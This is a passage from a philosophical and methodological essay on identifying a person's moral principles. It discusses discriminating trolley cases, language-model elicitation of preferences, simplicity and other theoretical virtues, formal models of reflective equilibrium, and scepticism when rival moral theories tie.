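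The researchers also built controversial pairs by replacing words in real sentences until two models disagreed. These pairs separated the models further, and the three weakest scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Finally, the researchers paired real sentences with altered versions that a model rated at least as probable. People usually preferred the real sentence, so every model scored below chance, and even the best one made errors that the random pairs had not revealed.

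The method needs no correct answers in advance, because when two models predict that people will prefer different sentences, at least one model must be wrong. The same is true when two principles imply conflicting verdicts on a case. A researcher could start with an ordinary case, such as a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient bad news, and change one detail at a time until two constitutions imply different verdicts.

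*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes a related technique from the study of perception, called "maximum differentiation competition", which holds one model's response fixed while making the other's as high or as low as possible, and then swaps the models. Philosophers do something similar by hand when they compare matched cases, such as the diverted trolley and the footbridge. In both cases one person dies and five live, so the usual difference in verdicts counts against the rule of saving the greater number.

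But this pair can't separate the means rule, the contact rule and the weighing rule, because the cases differ both in contact and in whether a death is used as a means. Two more cases complete the comparison.

| | Death is a means | Death is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily contact | Push a man off the footbridge | Shove a bystander to reach the switch |
| No bodily contact | Drop a man through the trapdoor | Divert the trolley |

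Researchers need all four cases because features can interact. Greene and colleagues, for example, found that personal force affected judgments only when the agent intended the harm. Someone who compared only the cases in the right-hand column might conclude that personal force never matters.

Matched cases can be designed without first listing the rival principles. Whatever the two cases share, such as a person's general reluctance to approve of killing, affects both verdicts, so a difference between the verdicts points to what changed between the cases. But the designer has to guess which changes are informative. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a study in which experts set two variables of an economic game to make the predictions of rival theories differ as much as possible. Their design cost more and revealed less than one chosen by computer.

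### When every rival is wrong

The routine can only choose among the rivals on its list. It would never select Foot's drug case, for example, because that case scores zero, even though the common verdict that the act is wrong would refute all three rules.

The simplest precaution is to include some cases on which the rivals agree. Another is to ask questions that look redundant. Each of the three rules forbids either the trapdoor or the shove but not both, so the answer to one should settle the other. If the person condemns both, either one answer is a slip or the person holds a principle not on the list, such as one that forbids both killing as a means and killing by contact.

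It also helps to check how probable the answers were under the whole list of rules. Suppose the person holds the unlisted rule that counts a death by contact as ten deaths, and so permits both the trapdoor and pushing a man to save a thousand. If one answer in ten is a slip, the listed rules together give two "permissible" answers a probability of only 6%. The update would still make the contact and weighing rules 47% probable each, as though one answer must have been a slip. If the person gave the same two answers again, the probability of all four would be about 0.5%. By then it would be reasonable to stop asking and run the extraction again with the new verdicts included.

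A principle can also be on the list in the wrong form. Psychologists choose questions during an experiment by *adaptive design optimization*, which repeats the cycle of scoring, asking and updating for each participant. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) tested this method in 1,600 simulated experiments comparing two theories of how memories fade. Each theory had adjustable numbers, such as the speed of forgetting, and the experimenter had to assume in advance which values were likely. Adaptive questions identified the right theory faster than a fixed set when these assumptions matched the simulated participants. When they did not match, the evidence at first favoured the wrong theory, and adaptive questions made the error worse.

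The same mistake can happen with the weighing rule. A researcher who assumes that a death used as a means counts as at most 500 deaths will take a refusal to push one man to save a thousand as proof of the means rule. But someone who follows the weighing rule and counts such a death as 100,000 would also refuse. Sloman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used three quarters of its questions to estimate the adjustable numbers before comparing the theories. They also recommend simulating participants who differ from the researcher's assumptions, to see whether the procedure still finds the right answer. Adaptive questions were the better choice when the simulated participants matched the researchers' assumptions, which is a reason to check the assumptions rather than give up the method.

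These checks can show that something is missing but not what it is. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to find out. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should kill, and included about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. The obvious way to improve a simple theory is to look at its largest errors. But if y is the observed choice, f the true pattern and g the theory's prediction, then

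average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + noise,

and in a large dataset the biggest errors are mostly noise. In the theory's single worst error, 99% of people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, at most 26% had done so.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the neural network's predictions, which smooth out such accidents. They looked for groups of dilemmas where the two differed, added a principle to the theory to account for each group, and repeated the process four times.

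| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

One added principle was that people should be saved before animals, whether or not they are crossing legally. The theory then mispredicted judgments about criminals, because participants did not fully extend this protection to them. The researchers tested this finding in a new experiment, in which people saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they did other humans. Two further experiments largely confirmed other patterns the method had found, including greater leniency towards children who cross illegally without an adult.

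The method needs a lot of data, because on small samples the neural network predicted choices less well than the simple theories. Pooling many people's verdicts provides enough data, but the resulting pattern describes the group and may not match any one member's principle. A model already trained on other people's behaviour might need fewer new verdicts. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes one candidate, Centaur, which consistently predicted behaviour better than established psychological models. Turning Centaur into a theory is still a task for future research.

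### Questions written by a language model

Language models can now write the cases. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a model interviews a person and then predicts the person's judgments on new cases. In one of three tests, GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the version, it presented borderline cases, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended questions.

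Predictions were better with the interviews than with no information about the person. In 6 of 10 comparisons across all three tests, the interviews also did better than a paragraph in which people described their own preferences, but the study was too small to establish a difference for the moral questions. People's descriptions of their own rules could be unreliable. In a test about email addresses, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

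The prompt told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but GPT-4 did not calculate how far rival principles disagreed. Li and colleagues suggested adding such a calculation. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses Bayesian experimental design to define the expected information gain of a model's questions, and *BED-LLM* (2025) and *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) apply the same theory. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected gain. The training did not carry over to types of task that the models had not practised, so a model trained on puzzles may still choose poor moral cases.

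A model that writes the questions can also influence the answers. In one interview, GPT-4 generated a question about whether it is ethical to steal bread "to feed a starving child", and the participant said yes, to help a child in need. A question about whether a child's hunger excuses robbing a baker might have drawn a less sympathetic answer. Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had shifted people's later judgments and found no sign that they had. But they compared groups, so opposite shifts in different people could have cancelled out. The check also did not cover answers given during the interview.

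In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 people that judgments about which of two acts is morally better can depend on how the researcher asks, even when the ways of asking should be equivalent. A sensible remedy is to have different writers word each important case, with some versions asking for a verdict on one act and others for a comparison of two. If the answer changes with the wording, researchers should not use it to decide between principles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to test different wordings on the same people, since differences between groups don't show how many individuals would change their answer.

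Missing details can have a similar effect. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people who talked through kidney decisions sometimes filled gaps in the description with different assumptions at different times. One participant first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. A case meant to test a principle about work should therefore state the patient's quality of life separately.

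### Strange cases and biased samples

A search for maximum disagreement tends to produce strange cases. Some of the sentences that Golan and colleagues built were barely English, and they warn that people may be inconsistent when comparing two sentences that are unacceptable in different ways. A search for moral cases could similarly produce one with a million cloned trolley drivers. It is disputed whether verdicts on extreme cases are good evidence at all, but the score can take their unreliability into account. If people slip 30% of the time on a bizarre case and 10% of the time on an ordinary one that divides the rivals equally well, the ordinary case scores more than four times as high. A researcher can estimate the slip rates by repeating a few cases of each kind, and can limit the search to cases that could really happen. However, some rivals may differ only on impossible cases, and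 the limited search could not tell those rivals apart.

Discriminating cases are also a poor sample for measuring fit. Two constitutions that are each right on 95% of ordinary cases can disagree on as many as 10% of them, and in that case each is right on half of the disagreements. If the routine tests only those, both constitutions will look no better than guessing. The table of word pairs in Golan and colleagues' study had a similar problem. It predicted people's choices quite well on random sentences but fell far below chance on controversial ones.

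The easiest remedy is to set aside a random sample of cases from the situations in which the principles will be used, and to measure fit only on those. If collecting verdicts for a separate sample is impractical, the researcher can choose cases at random, giving high-scoring cases a better chance but every case some chance, and then weight each verdict by one over the probability of choosing that case, so that a case with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts a hundred times. The estimate is then right on average, but a mistaken verdict on a heavily weighted case can change it a lot.

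## Choosing by simplicity and other theoretical virtues

Sometimes no case that is practical to ask about separates the remaining principles, or the person's answers are too inconsistent to decide between them. People then tend to prefer the principle that is simplest, explains the most or agrees best with their other beliefs. Philosophers call such features *theoretical virtues*. A virtue might be evidence that a principle is true, or it might only make the principle convenient or pleasing.

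### What could support each virtue

Philosophers list different theoretical virtues. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* focuses on consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth. The table also includes unity and fit with other beliefs.

| Virtue | What it means for a principle set | What might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It never yields contradictory verdicts | Contradictory verdicts can't both be true |
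| Simplicity | It has few principles and few basic concepts | Philosophers disagree |
| Unity | One principle accounts for several duties | Otherwise the duties' common pattern is a coincidence |
| Explanatory depth | Its principles are general enough to explain verdicts and not just restate them | Much the same as for unity |
| Fit with other beliefs | It agrees with what we believe about, say, psychology or persons | The evidence for those beliefs |

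These virtues don't all favour the same trolley rule. The means rule and the contact rule are equally simple, since each combines one ban with the same count of lives. The weighing rule has no ban but contains an adjustable number, and the five verdicts fit any weight of five or more. If adjustable numbers count as complexity, as they usually do in statistics, simplicity counts against the weighing rule but doesn't favour either of the other two. Explanatory depth might favour the means rule, if the idea that people are not tools explains it and nothing comparable explains the contact rule.

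Simplicity has two forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls elegance and parsimony. An elegant theory has few, concise principles, and a parsimonious one posits few kinds of thing. The two often conflict. When astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had observed it, they added a planet but kept the laws of motion simple. Someone who posits a special moral status of inviolability, as Kamm does, may likewise replace several bans with one principle but adds an extra kind of moral fact.

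### Ten duties or one principle

Zhao's argument for simplicity starts from a defence of common-cause explanations by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who built on Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together. Identical essays are likely if they did and almost impossible if they didn't, so the evidence favours the single cause unless it was very implausible to begin with.

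Suppose that ten kinds of act are wrong, among them injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. A pluralist such as Ross explains this by separate duties with nothing deeper in common. If we knew only that there were ten possible duties, any combination of them might have held, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. If these are equally likely, the actual pattern has a probability of 1/1,024. A unified theory holds instead that one feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If there are 20 candidate features, the theory allows only 20 patterns. If these are equally likely and include the actual pattern, its probability is 1/20.

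In general, with n possible duties and m possible features, the evidence favours the unified theory by a factor of 2^n/m. Here that is 1,024/20, or about 51. Someone who gave the two theories equal priors should now be 98% confident in the unified one. To still find pluralism more probable, someone would need a prior for it more than 51 times as high as their prior for the unified theory.

The figure of 51 depends heavily on its assumptions, including that each duty is as likely to hold as not. A pluralist could reply that, before we consult any verdicts, injuring people is more likely to be wrong than permissible. If each duty independently has a 90% chance of holding, all ten hold with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and the evidence favours pluralism by seven to one. If the chance is about 74% for each duty, the evidence favours neither theory.

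Another assumption is that there are only 20 features. But we could define a feature, such as "is an injury or a broken promise", for each of the 1,023 non-empty groups of the ten acts. If the unified theory could use any of these features, its advantage would almost vanish. The argument therefore works only if we have a prior reason to exclude gerrymandered features.

The choice of acts matters too. If someone compiled the list by picking ten acts that people condemn, we would expect "all ten are wrong" on either theory. A fair test would also include acts that people permit and check whether one feature separates them from the condemned acts.

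Finally, the single feature has to fit our judgments about cases. Breaking a promise to someone who has died may cause no suffering, so a theory based on suffering may fail to imply that it is wrong. Zhao allows for this. We must then weigh the theory's simplicity against its errors, and the result depends on how strongly we expected morality to be simple and how much we trust our judgments. Naturalists, who regard moral facts as part of the natural world, tend to expect simplicity because nature often has simple explanations. Non-naturalists have less reason to expect it.

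### If there are no moral facts

The argument treats simplicity as a sign of truth, so it works only if there are moral truths for a principle to match. Zhao calls anyone who accepts such truths a realist, even if they think the truths depend on human attitudes. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Some think "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact.

Some anti-realists, called quasi-realists, nevertheless want to talk of moral truth and probability. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that the strength of someone's disapproval already represents how seriously wrong they think an act is, which seems to leave nothing to represent how confident they are that it is wrong. Others have proposed that the degree of ambivalence could represent confidence. Zhao replies that it is unclear why ambivalence should obey the rules of probability, as the argument requires.

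Anti-realists could instead value simplicity because simple principles are easier to use. Zhao doubts that they are. Most people judge everyday cases without effort, but utilitarianism, which takes one sentence to state, may require difficult calculations to apply. This objection is weaker for a constitution, because a short one is easier to check and amend, whether or not it is true.

Shelly Kagan defends simplicity on moral grounds. He rejects "dangling distinctions", which are distinctions that no more general one explains. A slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matched all his intuitions about whom to help, but that would not justify the principle. The contact rule seems open to the same objection. But explanations have to stop somewhere, as Kagan admits, so every theory contains at least one dangling distinction. Zhao adds that most people accept some of them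 on reflection, such as the one between friends and strangers.

The remaining reason to prefer simplicity is personal taste. Jonathan Bennett, an anti-realist, wrote that he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao finds this a poor basis for condemning other people, who may not share the taste. He concludes that if realism is false, there may be no justification for letting simplicity overturn many moral judgments.

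Someone who extracts principles to predict a person's verdicts can avoid this dispute, because there are facts about what that person will say, whatever the status of morality. But the prior is then about psychology, and Zhao cites evidence that ordinary moral judgment comes from a fast, unconscious system sensitive to many features. A psychologist might therefore reasonably expect the true pattern in the verdicts to be complicated.

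### Principles as curves

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, develops the comparison with curve fitting by allowing for errors in the data. The points are moral intuitions, and the curve is a set of principles. If the curve is right, any gap between it and a point is an error in the intuition. A complex curve can pass through every point, while a simple one leaves larger errors. Under Bayes' rule, we judge each curve by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the intuitions when combined with some account of the errors. The more error we expect, the more we should prefer simple curves, because large errors make it hard to tell whether an apparent bend in the curve is real.

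Suppose a simple principle misses two of 20 verdicts and a complex one misses none. Let the prior odds be 16 to 1 for the simple principle, as they would be if the complex one needed four extra yes-or-no details and each halved its prior. If each verdict independently has a chance e of being mistaken, the probability of the verdicts is (1 − e)^20 under the complex principle and (1 − e)^18 e² under the simple one. Dividing the first by the second gives

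((1 − e)/e)².

| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | How far the verdicts favour the complex principle | Odds after including the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 to 1 | Complex, about 613 to 1 |
| 10% | 81 to 1 | Complex, about 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 16 to 1 | Even |
| 30% | 5.4 to 1 | Simple, about 3 to 1 |

Two people can therefore agree on every verdict and on the prior but choose different principles because they disagree about how reliable the verdicts are. Ross belongs at the top of the table. He thought that basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and wrote that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". Given his confidence, the calculation supports that preference.

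The list of verdicts is itself evidence about the error rate, so a defender of the simple principle can't just declare the verdicts unreliable. If 30% of verdicts were random mistakes, we would expect the true principle to miss about six of the 20, but neither candidate misses more than two. Someone who initially treated every error rate from zero to 50% as equally likely would, after seeing the list, favour the complex principle by about 12 to 1.

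This changes if the errors have a common source. Beckstead (2013) illustrates the point with two compasses. The needle of the first wavers evenly around north, so averaging many readings gives the right direction. The needle of the second wavers around a single reading taken from the first, so averaging more of its readings will not correct its bias. Suppose the two missed verdicts in the example are both about close-range killing, and a single bias, with a 10% chance of being present, would reverse both. They then count as one piece of evidence, worth 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1, and the simple principle is favored 16 to 9.

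Repeating a question can't detect such a bias, so Hanson looks for evidence of it in the origins of intuitions. He distrusts intuitions that arose from historical accident or that favour one's own group in hidden ways, and argues that intuitions about health care have both faults because they evolved partly to signal loyalty to allies. He proposes fitting principles to more trustworthy intuitions and then applying those principles to the suspect cases. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the method would work with any good evidence that some group of verdicts is unreliable.

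Beckstead concludes more generally that a few counterexamples of the same kind should seldom lead us to reject a theory that does well elsewhere. Our judgments about twenty variations on one trolley case, for example, may all contain the same error. He makes an exception for counterexamples like Parfit's two hells. Everyone in the first hell suffers greatly, and the second adds many people who suffer slightly less. The average principle ranks the second hell higher because its average is less bad. Beckstead considers this very strong evidence against the principle, since people who found it attractive were probably thinking about good lives, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

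Beckstead argues that these methods suit ethics as well as science, even though we reason about ethics without observation, because they also work in mathematics. If a fallible test keeps confirming a conjecture that nobody can prove, our confidence in the conjecture should still depend on our prior and on how often the test is wrong.

### Moral overfitting

A curve that fits both the pattern and the errors in its data is *overfitted* and usually predicts new points badly. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that ethicists run this risk when they revise a principle to suit each new counterexample. The argument applies to moral *models*, which are tools for predicting what is right or wrong from a description of a case. Unlike a moral law, which must hold without exception, a model can be useful even if it simplifies.

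Powers illustrates overfitting with Immanuel Kant. Kant's principle that we must treat humanity as an end, in every person, makes no distinction between men and women. But he accepted the husband's superiority in marriage, as people around him did. Adding a clause for that superiority makes the theory fit their judgments, but the clause is an arbitrary exception that would also excuse inequality in pay and public life. A more rigid theory would have shown those judgments to be suspect.

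Scientists have several defences against overfitting, but Powers doubts that they transfer easily to ethics. One is to hold back part of the data as a test. Powers asks how we would pick the cases and whether we have enough good ones to spare. Somebody with hundreds of verdicts from one person can hold some back, but the test shows only whether a principle predicts that person's verdicts. If an extractor had worked from the verdicts of Kant's neighbours, the held-back verdicts would have confirmed the clause about husbands, because the same prejudice had produced both sets.

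Another defence is to prefer the simpler of two equally good models. Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker, since a more complex model might explain more or cover more cases, and it isn't obvious how to weigh these advantages against the added complexity. Trusting whatever most models agree on doesn't help much either, because we most need guidance where good models disagree.

Powers's remedy is to revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "Someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the diverted trolley and the footbridge. It is less clear that it generates Frances Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is also heading for the five, and diverting the trolley makes it hit a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that if a model gives an odd verdict in the Tractor Case,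 perhaps we should leave the model unchanged and conclude that it wasn't designed for such cases.

This rule would prevent a principle from gaining a clause for every exotic story, and it keeps the trapdoor case, which also involves harming one person to save several. But as worded, it would leave out the fifth trolley verdict, against killing five to save one, which is the only verdict showing that the numbers matter when nobody uses a death as a means. Powers acknowledges that an untidy case may be important on other grounds. Developers who use such a model in an AI system also need to decide what the system should do in the cases the model leaves out.

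### Simple in which language?

How simple a principle looks depends on the words available, as "grue" shows. The definition of "grue" includes a date, but the same dependence can arise without anything so odd. We can call a killing *matched* if it involves both a death as a means and bodily contact, or neither. We can then compare the two bans in different vocabularies.

| Basic words | Ban on using a death as a means | Ban on killing by contact |
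|---|---|---|
| Means, contact | Never kill as a means | Never kill by contact |
| Means, matched | Never kill as a means | Never kill as a means in a matched way, or as a side effect in an unmatched way |
| Contact, matched | Never kill by contact in a matched way, or without contact in an unmatched way | Never kill by contact |

The bans forbid the same acts in every row, but which one is simpler depends on the vocabulary. All the killings in the five verdicts are matched, so we can't use the verdicts to choose a vocabulary. If we reject "matched" because it is less entrenched than "contact", as Goodman would, then entrenchment determines which ban we choose, because it fixes the vocabulary in which we compare their simplicity.

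Measuring length in computer code doesn't fully solve the problem. The shortest descriptions of a thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That amount hardly matters for a vast body of data, but it could easily exceed the difference in length between two one-sentence bans. Even in a fixed language, the shortest explanation may be absurd, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior.

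Parsimony has a similar weakness, because the number of kinds of thing a theory posits depends on how we divide the world into kinds. A theory with separate duties not to lie, mislead or break promises has three kinds of duty, or only one if we group them all as duties not to breach trust. An extractor that is set to favor short principles will measure length in the terms it has learned, so a principle can look simple just because it fits those terms.

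### Whether simplicity deserves any weight of its own

Douglas Portmore denies that simplicity is itself a virtue. He recognises four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. On his view, we should prefer one principle to ten duties if it unifies them, but its brevity gives us no further reason to prefer it. This seems right for Zhao's example, where the unified theory had an advantage because it allowed fewer patterns. A short principle that allowed every pattern, such as "do whatever is appropriate", would not have had that advantage.

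Sober rejects the search for a general justification of parsimony. He thinks that what makes it reasonable in one field "may have nothing in common with why it matters in another". We suspect the students of collaborating because we know how essays get written. To make the same inference in ethics, we would need to know similar things about where moral facts come from, and philosophers disagree about that. Michael Huemer has argued that the usual defences of parsimony in empirical science don't apply to typical philosophical disputes. He is still willing to overturn many common moral judgments, and Zhao attributes this to his view that biases and framing often distort them. Distrust of case judgments can therefore support revising them without any particular preference for simple theories.

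Another objection is that virtues can't be weighed against each other, so we can't say how many missed verdicts to accept in exchange for one fewer principle. Realists can answer this in principle, because simplicity and fit both affect how probable it is that a theory is true, and the calculation with 20 verdicts compared them that way. Zhao argues that anti-realists have no such common measure. If simplicity is only a convenience, nothing determines how much fit to give up for it, and perhaps it should only break ties. In practice realists are not much better off, since nobody knows how to establish prior odds of 16 to 1 for real moral principles.

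### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Formal models of reflective equilibrium have to state these trade-offs as numbers. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) begin with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. An agent accepts some of these sentences, its *commitments*, and looks for a *theory*, a set of sentences that implies them. Three measures determine how good the result is.

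- *Account* is higher the more closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher when few principles imply many sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is higher when the agent has kept more of its initial commitments.

The overall score is

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness,

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The agent chooses the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. According to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a summary of the group's work, this process always reaches a stable end point.

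In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) gives a small trolley example. An agent initially accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and that nobody may shove a man off a bridge to save five. A fourth sentence, that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, implies the first and third commitments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the fourth sentence as its only principle and stops accepting that the bystander may divert the trolley.

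A simplified score shows how much this depends on the weights. In this score, account is the share of the final commitments that the theory implies, systematicity is one divided by the number of principles in the theory, and faithfulness is the share of the initial commitments that remain among the final ones. Beisbart and colleagues use more elaborate formulas. The alternative to the single principle is a theory that lists the three initial verdicts.

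| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, diverting forbidden | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| List of three verdicts | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Shifting weight from systematicity to faithfulness reverses the result. With the same verdicts and logic, an agent either forbids diverting the trolley or continues to permit it, depending on these weights.

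Freivogel also ran the model on a large scale, using abstract sentences connected by random arguments. One set of simulations compared pairs of agents with different starting commitments in 13,000 logical structures. Another took 30 structures with seven sentences each and tried all 2,186 possible starting points, since an agent can accept, reject or ignore each sentence but must take a view on at least one. The process did not lead to unique results. Even a single agent can reach different results, because the program chooses at random when candidates tie. But the process did increase agreement, and Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium permits several justified outcomes, though not just any outcome.

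These simulations all used the weights from the trolley example, which Freivogel had chosen because they often led to full equilibria, so they don't measure the effect of changing the weights. Other tests of the model suggest that the effect is considerable. The model did better than more conservative ways of revising commitments only under some weightings, generally those that weighted account and systematicity heavily.

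Agreement may also depend on how one models the method. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Researchers who extract principles from real verdicts could usefully repeat the search with several weights on simplicity and report the weight at which the preferred principle changes.

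## What to believe and do while rivals remain

When neither new cases nor the theoretical virtues single out one principle, a person can suspend judgment about the remaining ones. They can't as easily avoid choosing how to act, because doing nothing, such as leaving the lever alone in a trolley case, is also a choice.

### A sceptical argument about moral theories

In a 2022 paper, Baumann argues that ties between moral theories should make us doubt even the best of them. He adapts an argument against scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories give us knowledge of unobservable things such as electrons. The moral version has three premises.

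1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdict on every case.
2. Some of those rivals are just as believable.
3. When two rivals are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both.

It follows that we should withhold belief from even our best moral theories. Baumann develops this argument in his 2025 book. No reply to the book seems to have appeared yet, so the objections he answers himself are the best place to start.

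He considers the first premise almost trivial, because methods such as consequentializing can produce a rival to nearly any theory if the rival need not be plausible. Baumann, in *Skeptical Repercussions*, adds that a sceptic about ethics has less to prove than a sceptic about science. Scientific theories cover separate fields, so a tie between two theories in physics would not affect biology or chemistry. A moral theory is supposed to cover nearly every case, so a single good rival to the best theory would be enough to support scepticism about ethics.

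A critic could still deny that the theories conflict. Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics text. The new text seems to contradict the old one, but it only uses the words differently. Dreier similarly holds that consequentializing a theory only changes its notation. Baumann replies that we learn what "electron" means from physics, whereas we understand "good outcome" before we adopt any moral theory, so a deontologist who denies that only good outcomes matter really disagrees with a consequentialist. This reply is weaker for the two-level counterpart of the means rule, which does not use "better outcome" in any ordinary sense.

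One objection to the second premise is that one theory may be simpler or explain more than its rivals. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, holds that such virtues make a theory convenient to use but no more likely to be true. Baumann prefers the milder answer that different virtues may favour different theories and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Consequentialists can point to the appeal of doing what is best, and their opponents can answer that consequentialism gives the wrong reasons even when its verdicts are right.

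Baumann also thinks that history counts against relying on theoretical virtues such as simplicity in ethics. In science, later evidence has often confirmed the choice of a simpler theory, such as Kepler's elliptical orbits. Consequentialists have long said that their theory is simpler, but this has not persuaded their opponents. This is weak evidence for his view, because it shows only that philosophers disagree about how much simplicity matters. His conclusion also depends on the best moral theory having an equally believable rival, but he admits that nobody knows which theory is best, so nobody can yet show that it has one.

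A realist can object to the third premise that a claim may be true even if we can never have enough evidence to know it. The number of stars in the universe is either odd or even, though we may never learn which. Similarly, one moral theory may be true even if we can never tell which. Baumann follows the philosopher Crispin Wright in finding this much less plausible for ethics. We can't count the stars because they are too far away and our instruments are too poor, but nothing comparable keeps us from discovering what makes everyday acts right or wrong. Ethics seems to him more like language, where it is hard to believe that a word has a correct meaning its speakers could never discover.

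But a realist can accept the third premise and still make the point about the stars. Someone can be certain that the number of stars is odd or even while withholding belief about which it is. The objection defends the claim that there are moral truths, but not anyone's claim to know them. To keep believing one particular theory, a person would have to claim direct insight into why acts are right, while granting that this insight changes no verdict and gives the theory no advantage in simplicity or any other virtue. Baumann reasonably finds that too much to accept.

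Someone who withholds belief can also have degrees of confidence. A person with no belief about how a coin will land can still give heads a probability of one half. Baumann thinks it obvious that we should not respond to a tie by becoming, for example, 30% Kantian and 25% consequentialist. But he offers little argument for this, and people who have to act may need such numbers.

### Keeping the verdicts without the explanations

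A realist might give up on knowing why acts are right and still claim to know which acts are right, since the rival theories agree about that. Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, calls this *constructive deonticism* and tentatively endorses it. On this view, accepting a moral theory means believing its verdicts and suspending belief in its explanations. The view is modelled on van Fraassen's account of science, in which accepting a theory involves believing only what it implies about observable things. A human rights lawyer, for instance, might argue for a new right because the existing legal framework protects people well, and remain agnostic about whether human rights exist.

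Baumann doubts that many moral realists would be satisfied with this, since philosophers of science count van Fraassen as an opponent of realism. He also doesn't think it helps to say that an act is wrong either because it fails to maximise utility or because it breaks a Kantian principle, whichever is true. He compares this to a sixteenth-century astronomer announcing that either the earth or the sun is at the centre of the solar system.

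A more serious worry is that doubt about the explanations could lead to doubt about the verdicts. Many people think a verdict is better justified if a plausible principle supports it. If we should not believe the principle, the verdict loses that support. But the sceptical argument relies on the verdicts as the evidence that rival theories fit equally well, so it undermines itself if it leads us to reject the verdicts. Baumann thinks the best response is that verdicts have some justification independent of any theory, though he leaves open whether they have enough. This is a problem for ethicists extracting principles, but not for psychologists who only want to predict verdicts.

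### Whether agreement among rivals supports a verdict

Parfit hoped that convergence between moral theories would make us more confident in the verdicts they share. Baumann disagrees. The theories contradict each other, so at most one is true, and he argues that support from false theories should not count.

As a general claim, this is mistaken. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a single infection and gives three possibilities a probability of 30% each. The doctor believes that a certain drug cures the first infection and does nothing for the other two, so the chance that it will work is between 30% and 40%. Then the doctor learns that it cures all three. At least two of the three diagnoses are false, but the chance that the drug will work is now at least 90%. In general, if theories T₁ to Tₙ exclude each other and each implies a verdict V, then

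P(V) ≥ P(T₁) + … + P(Tₙ).

Discovering that rival theories agree on a verdict can give us good reason to be more confident in it, even if we never find out which theory is true.

Baumann's conclusion is right, however, when theorists have adjusted their theories to fit the verdict. *Looking Back and Ahead* suggests that much of the convergence in ethics came about this way. For example, a critic objects that consequentialism would require a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, and the consequentialist revises the account of good outcomes until the conviction counts as wrong. Because the revision was made to fit the common belief that the conviction is wrong, the resulting agreement adds no support for that belief. The revised theory also doesn't automatically deserve the confidence that people had in the original, just as the patient's chances would not have improved if the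 doctor had rewritten two of the diagnoses so that the drug would cure them.

The same distinction applies to extracted principles. The means, contact and weighing rules agree about the five trolley verdicts because an extractor looks for rules that reproduce them, so their agreement gives no new reason to think that pushing the man is wrong. Agreement about an unjudged case can be evidence, but only as strong as our total confidence in the rules. All three rules permit the doctor to manufacture Foot's drug, so somebody who gave each rule a probability of 30% would have to be at least 90% confident that the person who gave the five verdicts will permit it too. Since many people condemn it, a combined probability of 90% was probably far too high for three simple rules.

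### Four ways to act

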